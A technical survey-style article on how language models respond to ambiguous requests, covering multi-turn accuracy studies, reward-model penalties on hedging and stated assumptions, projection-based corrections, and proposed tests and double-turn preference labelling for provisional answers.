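GPT-5-nano was instructed to label a response "only answered" if it gave any substantive answer and contained no refusal or clarifying question. One of the study's examples is "Who played Annie?", which could refer to films from 1982, 1999 or 2014. The label would cover a silent commitment ("Aileen Quinn"), a vague hedge ("I think it was Aileen Quinn"), a provisional answer ("Aileen Quinn, in the 1982 film") and a list of all three actresses. A provisional answer that ended with "or did you mean a later version?" would count as both an answer and a clarifying question.

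The judge marked between 81% and 93% of responses to ambiguous questions as "only answered", depending on the model. These percentages don't show how many of those responses were silent commitments.

The labels also contradict one another. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asked for clarification on about 0.3% and refused none, so at least 99.2% of its responses should have been labeled "only answered", but the judge gave that label to 91.7%. A similar shortfall appears for questions that the dataset's annotators had already disambiguated, so the gap is probably due to judging error rather than provisional answers that the other labels missed. There is less room for such errors if the judge records only simple features, such as whether the response names a film, and a program derives the label from them.

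### Early answers in longer conversations

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when missing information arrives a piece at a time. The researchers took about 600 complete instructions from six tasks, including coding, database queries and school maths, and split each into short pieces called shards. An example from the paper's first version (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards add that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

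Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in shards over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the shards into a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Results also became erratic, with a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points on average. Telling GPT-4o in its instructions that users might leave things out and that it could ask raised its score by only about one point.

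In the coding and maths tasks, the researchers also grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. Scores averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers could not make this comparison for the other four tasks, because the models nearly always answered on the first turn.

Newer models still lose accuracy, though perhaps less than older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the method to questions that require combining several facts and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B. Average scores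 fell by 17% when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when they could search documents using everything the user had said so far. These smaller drops come from a different kind of task, so they don't show that newer models have improved.

### Does answering early cause the drop?

The comparison of early and late first attempts can't settle this, because a model might answer early when it has misread the problem, and the misreading might also spoil its later answers. Laban and colleagues score each conversation by its best attempt, which gives early answerers extra chances and makes their low scores more striking. But a conversation also ends as soon as the model is right. If "the final fifth" refers to turns that took place, a correct first attempt always falls in the late group, because no turn comes after it. That alone would raise the late group's score.

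Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. At the end of a conversation, the user told the model that its solutions so far were wrong and restated every requirement in one list. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. So something in the earlier turns still lowered its score, even though it had all the information. Its old answers are a plausible cause. Correct programs from the multi-turn conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from complete instructions, possibly because remnants of early assumptions stayed in the code.

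In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied when they asked the diagnostic question. They split 1,035 medical cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models. Some conversations opened with the question and an instruction to wait until the model had enough information. In the others, the question came after all the evidence. When the question came first, models gave more than 55% of their first answers within two turns. The table gives accuracy on the largest group of cases for four models that nearly always reached a final answer.

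| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |

Fang and colleagues say early answering is the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Their main evidence is that first answers were much worse than answers based on the whole case, which is unsurprising because the model had seen only part of the case. The last two columns show the lasting effect of answering early. GPT-5-mini ended almost as accurate as if it had waited, because it corrected a wrong first answer in 20% of cases and abandoned a right one in only 1.7%. The two Med42 models, both tuned for medicine, ended 11 to 14 points lower than when they got the question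 last. Answering early seems to lower final accuracy mostly in models that are poor at revising their answers.

Training can also reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught five models to hold back during the middle turns and, on the final turn, to match the answer they would have given to a complete instruction. This closed much of the gap, but the training changed both behaviors at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

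None of these studies compared early answers that leave their assumptions unstated with provisional answers that state them. Their results support waiting over committing early, at least for weaker models. Stating an assumption might reduce the harm from committing early, since the model would have a specific sentence to take back when new information arrives. But it might also make the model more likely to keep the assumption, so a developer would have to test the effect.

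### Knowing when there is enough information

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model gathered the information it needed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point to a medical benchmark on which a mid-sized model was right in 60% to 70% of cases using only the incomplete opening description. They built 5,251 problems to remove the benefit of lucky guesses. In each problem, several answers fit the opening information, and each of those answers is used in turn as the correct one. For example, if a model knows only that an animal can swim, the animal might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the penguin takes three questions.

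The researchers scored whether a model had obtained enough information to determine the answer separately from whether its answer was correct. Models usually detected that information was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too soon. Huang and colleagues found that a poor first question did little damage if the model kept asking. Models gathered enough information nearly as often when only their second question was useful as when the conversation began well. This work compares asking with answering too soon, and a provisional answer would count as stopping.

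### A test to run before and after training

The test needs three versions of each request.

| Version | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Who played Annie?" | Which of the six responses the model gives |
| Disambiguated, one for each interpretation | "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" | Whether the model has the answer |
| Clear, of the same kind | "Who played Forrest Gump?" | Needless questions and needless assumptions |

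A developer who doesn't test a model on the disambiguated versions of a question might blame it for ignoring an interpretation when it didn't know the answer. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4.1 could answer every disambiguated version of an ambiguous question only 21.4% of the time.

People should write or check all three versions. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* tested ten models as detectors of underspecified questions, and the best was right 71% of the time. Having models rewrite the unclear questions raised GPT-4o's score on one set from 37.0% to 57.3%, but the rewriting models could see the correct answers and may have made some questions easier as well as clearer. It is safer to write the disambiguated versions from a list of interpretations, without seeing the answers.

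When a request unfolds over several turns, each turn needs a label for whether the model has enough information yet. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a set of 423 such conversations. In 21% of the original pool, all the information came early, so that a model couldn't simply learn to wait for the last turn. Eight people checked the labels and found that the generated conversations often treated a detail as essential when it only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A test with that flaw would penalise a model for making a sensible assumption.

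The developer then runs three measurements:

1. **Recognition.** In a fresh conversation, ask the model whether the request has more than one likely interpretation and what the interpretations are. Include the clear requests, and subtract the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections.
2. **Behaviour.** Send each request with no mention of ambiguity, and sort the response into one of the six types. Repeat this about ten times per request, since single runs vary so much.
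3. **Recovery.** Continue with a scripted message such as "I meant the 2014 film", and check whether the next answer fits. Use each interpretation in turn as the intended one, so that always guessing the most popular film doesn't look like skill.

In some recovery conversations, the user should confirm the model's interpretation instead of changing it. Otherwise, a model that drops its answer whenever the user replies would score well. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses a similar design, with matched conversations in which the user either keeps or revises a requirement. A simulated user writes most of the messages, but those that propose, accept or reject a change have fixed wording, so every model receives the same correction.

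Scoring should use the last answer, as *MAIGO* (2026) does in its version of the shard test, because the user leaves with that one. The script always includes the correction, so the recovery measurement can't estimate *d*, the share of misunderstood users who would object.

After training, the developer repeats all three measurements on requests that the model didn't see in training. Provisional answers should become more common on ambiguous requests where guessing is reasonable, but not on clear ones. Accuracy on the disambiguated versions shouldn't fall. The number of requests limits how small a change the test can detect. If 10% of responses are provisional before training, a test with 100 requests can't reliably distinguish a change of less than about 8 percentage points from chance. With 500 requests, the limit is about 4 points.

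### Scoring the responses

For each response, a judge records how many interpretations it answers, whether a reader can tell which one it follows, whether it includes a question for the user, whether it expresses lower confidence, and how much work it would take to switch to another interpretation. These features determine the response's type.

| Type | Interpretations answered | Deciding feature |
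|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | One | Nothing shows which one the model chose |
| Vague hedge | One | As above, but with lower confidence |
| Provisional answer | One | The choice is visible and the user can change it in a line or so |
| Multi-answer | Two or more | Each answer is usable |
| Clarifying question | None | Asks the user to choose or to add something |
| Abstention | None | Declines because information is missing |

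A response still counts as a commitment if the model's choice is visible but would be slow to change, as in a long research report. An answer can end with a question and still be provisional, and the judge records the question separately. It also helps to record whether the model stated its assumption or only implied it. "Aileen Quinn, in the 1982 film" counts as provisional, but a hurried reader could miss the date more easily there than in "I've assumed you mean the 1982 film."

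Suppose a model answers "Who played Annie?" with "I'm fairly sure it was Aileen Quinn." This is a vague hedge, because the model expresses less confidence but doesn't show which interpretation it is answering. After training, it gives a provisional answer: "Aileen Quinn, if you mean the 1982 film. Tell me if it's a later one." The script then sends "I meant the 2014 film", and the model recovers if it names Quvenzhané Wallis. If it insists on Aileen Quinn, it stated its assumption but didn't revise its answer when the assumption was corrected.

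The snowball problem shows why recovery should be scored as more than pass or fail. Suppose the user has said that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but hasn't mentioned melting. "Three hours" is a silent commitment, and "Three hours, assuming none of them melt" is provisional. Both would count as answer attempts under Laban and Hayashi's labels. The user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay now gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. A model might instead start from its old answer of three hours, work out that 24 snowballs have melted by then, and add the 72 minutes needed to replace them, which gives four hours and 12 minutes. This uses the correction but leaves out the snowballs that melt during those 72 minutes. The judge should record it as a partial recovery, separate from ignoring the correction.

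## Testing reward models for a penalty on hedging

If a reward model scores a response lower for stating an assumption than for making it silently, training will discourage provisional answers, even in a model that used to give them often. Developers can check for this before training by writing two responses that differ in a single phrase and comparing their scores. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2024, using expressions of factual doubt such as "I'm not entirely sure", and most of the reward models they tried gave lower scores to responses with these expressions.

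### Early evidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project score replies to questions about the capitals of countries. The replies were built on 30 phrases that language models commonly use. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") averaged 4.03, strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") 0.82, and weakened ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") −1.86. Given the gap of 5.9 between plain and weakened replies, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

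The reward model scored both weakened and strengthened replies below plain ones, although participants in a separate experiment relied on strengthened replies slightly more often than on plain ones (89% and 86%). They relied on weakened replies about 10% of the time. The reward model therefore seems to have penalised any comment on confidence, and comments expressing doubt most of all.

To find the source of the penalty, Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data used to train the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons annotators chose weakened texts about 9% less often than plain ones. They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, but the weakened texts may also have been worse answers in other ways.

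The bias in the data is also much smaller than the penalty in the scores. If "9% less often" means a split of roughly 54.5 to 45.5, the corresponding difference in score is only about 0.18. A hedge makes up most of a six-word reply about a capital city but very little of a long answer, which may explain part of the mismatch. For the same reason, penalties measured on very short replies may not hold for long ones.

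Preference data can also teach a reward model to favor hedging. In one training set in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the chosen responses contained more hedge words than the rejected ones. Training on it raised the correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedge words from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen responses were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so this didn't isolate the effect of hedging. Still, counting the hedge words in the chosen and rejected responses is an easy check to make before training.

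### Two repairs for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence ratings instead of phrases. They used a prompt that explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad.

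The researchers proposed two repairs for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that also trains a policy on its own scored responses. PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes ordinary preference pairs and makes two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence and one with a random low confidence. It then fine-tunes the reward model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_w, \text{high}) - R(y_w, \text{low})\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_l, \text{low}) - R(y_l, \text{high})\big)$$

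where *R* is the score, *y_w* the preferred response and *y_l* the rejected one. The first term teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses, and the second teaches it to favour low confidence on bad ones. PPO training then uses the repaired reward model in place of the original.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask the policy to state its confidence. Before scoring a response, the method removes the stated confidence, so the reward model can't favour a high number. It then adjusts the resulting score:

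$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score without the confidence line, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 2.0 receives a reward of 2.8 if the policy stated a confidence of 0.9, and 1.4 if it stated 0.2. A response that scores 0.4 receives −0.08 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.76 at 0.2. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for responses that score above average.

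The table shows the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it answered without written reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, so lower is better.

| Test | Plain PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
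| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Accuracy stayed about the same in most tests, and so did scores for general conversation. But the maths model was right only about 11% of the time and remained far too confident after either repair. On SciQ, stated confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, falling from 0.65 to 0.61 with PPO-M and to 0.59 with PPO-C on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Calibration error on SciQ probably fell because confidence as a whole moved closer to the model's average accuracy.

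Another weakness of PPO-C is that it compares each score with an average taken across prompts, although preference training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If the reward model gives low scores to all answers on some topic, the policy will get more reward by stating low confidence on that topic, even when its answers are right.

### Five reward models and four datasets

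*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on hedging phrases. Three were Skywork models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, which is built on the language model DeBERTa. The questions came from PlausibleQA, BigBench, MMLU and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

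For a reward model that is capable of the task, the researchers set out the order the scores should follow:

$$r(\text{direct, right}) \ge r(\text{hedged, right}) \ge r(\text{hedged, wrong}) \ge r(\text{direct, wrong})$$

None of the five reward models followed it. Hedging the right answer lowered the rate at which they scored it above a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after the researchers' correction. The last two columns are simple averages over the four datasets.

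| Reward model | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | Direct right answer beats its hedged version* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% |
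| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% |

*On questions where the reward model ranked the direct answers correctly.

Before the correction, the four newer models nearly always preferred right answers without a hedge, which matches the desired order, but they usually preferred wrong answers without a hedge too. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The penalty on hedging also varied by subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA but only 6% of the time on maths.

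### Removing the hedging direction

The correction works on a reward model's hidden state, the long list of numbers *h* that it computes from a prompt and response just before its last layer turns them into a score. Fein and colleagues collected hidden states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference gives a direction *p* that stands for hedging. The researchers then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along *p*:

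$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength α sets how much of it to remove, and at α = 1 the projection removes all of it.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the score is the first minus twice the second. In the table below, the hedged responses have a mean hidden state of (7.5, 4.5), and the direct ones have a mean of (4.5, 0.5). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives *p* = (0.6, 0.8). For the hedged right answer, *h* is (8, 4), so *p* · *h* is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* leaves (3.2, −2.4), and the score rises from 0 to 8.

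| Response | Hidden state | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, right | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Hedged, right | (8, 4) | 0.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Hedged, wrong | (7, 5) | −3.0 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| Direct, wrong | (4, 1) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

With no correction, the hedged right answer scores below the direct wrong one. Full projection fixes this by removing the effect of hedging on the score, so each answer, right or wrong, ties with its hedged version. If α is too high, the penalty becomes a bonus, and each hedged answer scores above its direct version, whether right or wrong. No value of α penalizes hedging on right answers and rewards it on wrong ones, because in this example projection changes the effect of a hedge by the same amount in both cases.

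Real reward models kept some of that distinction. After projection, they scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version 59% to 72% of the time on questions they had ranked correctly, and 33% to 48% of the time on questions they had ranked wrongly. A direct right answer should score higher than its hedged version, but the correction made this less frequent. Among the newer models, the rate fell from at least 95% to between 63% and 72%.

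The researchers also applied projection to labels reading "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", building a separate direction for each level. They measured whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions the models ranked correctly. The table gives the correlation, where 0 means no relationship and higher is better.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
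|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The right strength depends on the reward model. Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated. The paper describes the gains as significant for every model, although the rise from 0.350 to 0.353 is within the margin of error. A developer should choose α separately for each reward model, using questions set aside for the purpose.

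Removing the hedging direction did little harm to general performance. The paper reports an average accuracy of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after, though its figures for the individual models average 70.2% before and 69.8% after. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6.

GPT-5.1 also rated 257 response pairs from that benchmark in which projection had reversed the preference. The newly preferred responses expressed more uncertainty, scoring 3.29 on a scale of 1 to 10, against 2.40 for the others. Projection therefore worked as intended on unfamiliar prompts, but these ratings don't measure whether the new preferences were better.

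### How a correction can cause new problems

When the last layer is linear, removing *p* from every hidden state has the same effect as removing it once from that layer's weights. In the two-number example, changing the weights from (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2) produces the column for α = 1. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights in a similar way. It learns directions for attributes such as length and confidence, then works out which ones affect the scores most in a new dataset. It raised average accuracy by 7 to 18 points on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. If the confidence direction also picks up stated assumptions, the edit would change the scores of responses that state them, so a developer would want to check for this.

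Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter but overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

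A length penalty would also directly discourage stated assumptions, because they add words. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A stated assumption of 15 tokens would therefore lower the reward by 0.6 or 1.2 points. Both amounts exceed the gap of 0.5 between the silent commitment and the provisional answer in the earlier preference-training example.

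Projection can also change the strength of training. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. Many training methods penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point. If that penalty stays the same while rewards shrink, the policy learns less from the rewards. GRPO mostly avoids this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

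### When a hedge deserves a lower score

Some penalty on hedging is justified. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people played 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI helper. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the helper hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. When it also hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds, they made the right choice only 66% of the time in those rounds. An unnecessary hedge on a known answer makes the answer worse, because people go and check something they could have used.

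False confidence had a longer-lasting effect than needless hedging. When the helper sounded sure of five wrong answers in the early rounds, players averaged 76% at first and only 86% later, even though its wording had become reliable by then. Players who had seen needless hedges recovered to 98%.

Ulmer and colleagues review research on human speakers that supports the same conclusion. Confident speakers are more persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements holds up better. Raters who judge a single answer and never find out whether it was wrong experience the initial persuasive effect of confidence but not the later loss of trust.

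The text alone, which is all a reward model has as input, doesn't always show whether a hedge is deserved. "I think it's Nouakchott" is needlessly cautious if the policy always answers the question correctly, but accurate if the policy is guessing. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how often the policy is right, which scoring rules for confidence take into account.

The invented numbers from the earlier comparison give a rough guide to how large the penalty should be. At a 70% chance of choosing the right interpretation, an empty hedge is worth about 0.762, a silent commitment 0.772 and a stated assumption 0.906. The reward model should therefore score the empty hedge slightly below the silent commitment, and the stated assumption well above both. It should favour the silent commitment only when the interpretation is about 98% certain, because the effort of reading the assumption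 then outweighs the effort it saves in corrections.

### What nobody has tested

All these experiments compared confident answers with answers that expressed factual doubt, either in a phrase or as a confidence level. A benchmark or a rater could judge the answers right or wrong. "Assuming you mean the 1967 film" expresses no doubt about the facts, so a reward model might treat it as useful detail, a hedge, or clutter.

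The hedge in Fein and colleagues' test also had fixed wording, and removing a single direction eliminated most of the difference between the hedged and direct hidden states. Stated assumptions vary much more, since each names a different film, team or city. They may not share one direction that a projection could remove.

No published study appears to have tested whether reward models penalise stated assumptions about what the user meant. The closest work, *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), scores assistants rather than reward models. Its simulated user has a fixed interpretation in mind and corrects any assumption that conflicts with it. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation without guidance about ambiguity and 0.28 when instructed to ask, but the conversations also grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The test counts a wrong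 assumption the same whether or not the assistant stated it, so the results compare answering with asking but don't show whether the assistant should state its assumptions.

### A minimal-pair test for stated assumptions

A developer can fill this gap with minimal pairs, which are responses that differ only in the feature under test. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", the responses could be as follows.

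| Type | Response |
|---|---|
| Silent commitment | "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, the python whose name is Kaa." |
| Stated assumption | "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, assuming you mean the 1967 film." |
| Empty hedge | "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, though I am not entirely sure." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the 1967 film or the one from 2016?" |

Each response has 11 words, so length shouldn't explain a difference in score. The developer should also match the number of tokens, which can vary between reward models. The detail about Kaa pads the silent commitment without revealing which film the model chose. Such details may themselves affect the score, so the test needs several kinds of filler.

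Every question also needs a clear version, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film of The Jungle Book?", where the stated assumption only repeats what the user wrote. If the reward model responds to ambiguity, stating the assumption should affect the score more favourably on the ambiguous version than on the clear one. A reward model that simply penalises the words "assuming you mean" will lower both scores by the same amount.

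Suppose the average scores came out like this:

| Response | Ambiguous question | Clear question |
|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Stated assumption | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Empty hedge | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Clarifying question | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Stating the assumption lowers the score by 0.9 points on the clear question and 0.6 on the ambiguous one. The penalty is slightly smaller when the question is ambiguous, but the reward model still predicts that raters would choose the silent commitment about 65% of the time, which is a bias against provisional answers. The empty hedge lowers the score by 1.5 points on the ambiguous question, so the reward model does distinguish it from the stated assumption. Similar scores for the two would have suggested that the reward model treats both as expressions of doubt.

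The clarifying question scores 1.7 points below the stated assumption on the ambiguous version, although the two are worth almost the same at a 70% chance of guessing right. A gap that large would suggest a separate bias against questions, perhaps because raters never saw the turn that followed. The developer can test for this bias by including requests where asking is clearly better, such as "clean up my desktop", and checking whether the question scores highest.

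The test items could come from Dutta and colleagues, who expanded 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 variants, one for each interpretation. The developer should have people estimate how likely each interpretation is, because AmbigQA's labels tend to overstate ambiguity. It also helps to leave out questions where the reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one even when the wording is clear. Each remaining question should appear once for each interpretation, with that interpretation as the answer, so that a preference for the 1967 film isn't mistaken for a preference about wording.

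The assumptions need varied wording at both the start and the end of the response. Some should only imply the choice, as in "in the 1967 film", to show whether the reward model penalizes the information or the explicit statement of it. With 300 questions, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This margin depends on the number of questions, not the number of variants, because variants of the same question aren't independent.

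If the test finds a bias, projection is a poor way to fix it. The reward model should score stated assumptions higher on ambiguous questions and slightly lower on clear ones, but removing a direction for them would leave its scores largely unaffected by them on both. The approach behind PPO-M, which fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses and the reverse on bad ones, fits better. Here, the developer would fine-tune it to score answers that state an assumption higher on ambiguous questions, and answers that don't higher on clear ones.

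The developer then needs to test the repaired reward model on responses that a policy writes, since these may contain high-scoring wording that the minimal pairs don't. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two policies. Each could write 64 responses to every request in a new set, and the developer would keep the one the reward model scores highest. If the repair worked, the kept responses should include more provisional answers to ambiguous requests than before, without more needless assumptions on clear ones. The developer should also check their length, accuracy and stated confidence, in case the reward model is now biased on one of these instead.

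## Labelling preferences by what happens in later turns

Repairing a reward model does little good if it is then trained on new preference labels with the same bias. Developers can instead change how they label responses, judging each one by the answer the user eventually gets. Research on such labels mostly compares clarifying questions with direct answers or with each other.

### What a rater sees in one turn

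Raters who judge a single turn never see the answer that a clarifying question leads to. To a rater who has the 1982 film in mind, "Aileen Quinn" is a complete and correct reply to "Who played Annie?", while "Which film do you mean?" has no benefit yet. The direct answer fails only users who meant another film, and those users don't get to rate it.

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of this argument. It describes two separate problems. First, raters have to guess what the user wanted, and their tastes may differ from the user's. For example, they may like a long answer that covers every case, which the user then has to read. Second, training on single turns undervalues any response whose benefit comes in later turns, however well the raters guess.

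In the study, an automatic classifier marked 142 of 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, as lacking something essential to a good answer. GPT-4 most often answered such queries directly. The researchers then had GPT-4 recommend films to a simulated user with up to four requirements, some of them unstated. Asking a few questions scored nothing in the first turn, but the recommendations in the second turn met more of the requirements than direct answers did, especially when the request stated at most one requirement. The simulated user always cooperated with questions, but real users may not.

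The idea that raters cause this behaviour is a conjecture, because none of the experiments compared models trained on different labels. GPT-4 might answer directly for other reasons, such as learning from text in which answers usually follow questions. Its recommendations improved when a prompt told it to ask about important missing details, so it could ask useful questions but didn't by default. This result is consistent with the labelling explanation but doesn't confirm it.

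### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues changed how responses are labelled. Their double-turn method starts with a query that has several accepted answers and creates one simulated user for each answer. When a candidate response is a clarifying question, each user replies to it, and the model then answers each user separately. The candidate's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer gets the same kind of score without a second turn. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

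Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", meaning the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films respectively. Suppose also that the model can name the lead in the 1982 and 2014 films but not Alicia Morton, who played Annie in 1999.

| Candidate | User who means 1982 | User who means 1999 | User who means 2014 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aileen Quinn" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Do you mean a film or the stage show?" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1/3 |
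| "Do you mean the film from 1982, 1999 or 2014?" | Right | Wrong | Right | 2/3 |

The second candidate, the question about the stage show, fails because all three users reply "a film" and the model then answers "Aileen Quinn" each time. The question about years therefore beats both other candidates, and the direct answer beats the question about the stage show under the tie rule. Each comparison becomes a preference pair for DPO.

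If the model could name only Aileen Quinn, the question about years would also score 1/3 and lose to the direct answer. The labels thus depend on both whether the query is ambiguous and whether the model can use the reply.

In the experiments, each training query had six candidate questions, and the version that could choose whether to ask also had one direct answer. A small fine-tuned model simulated the users during training and GPT-4 simulated them during testing, so that the system wouldn't simply adapt to one simulator.

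### Results on AmbigQA

The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers each on average. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when more of the system's answers are right and when they cover more of the accepted answers.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
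| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among the systems that always ask, double-turn labels beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Every candidate in that comparison was a clarifying question, so the result shows that a reward model trained on single turns is poor at choosing between questions. The comparison doesn't test whether such a model, or a human rater, prefers a presumptuous answer over a clarifying question.

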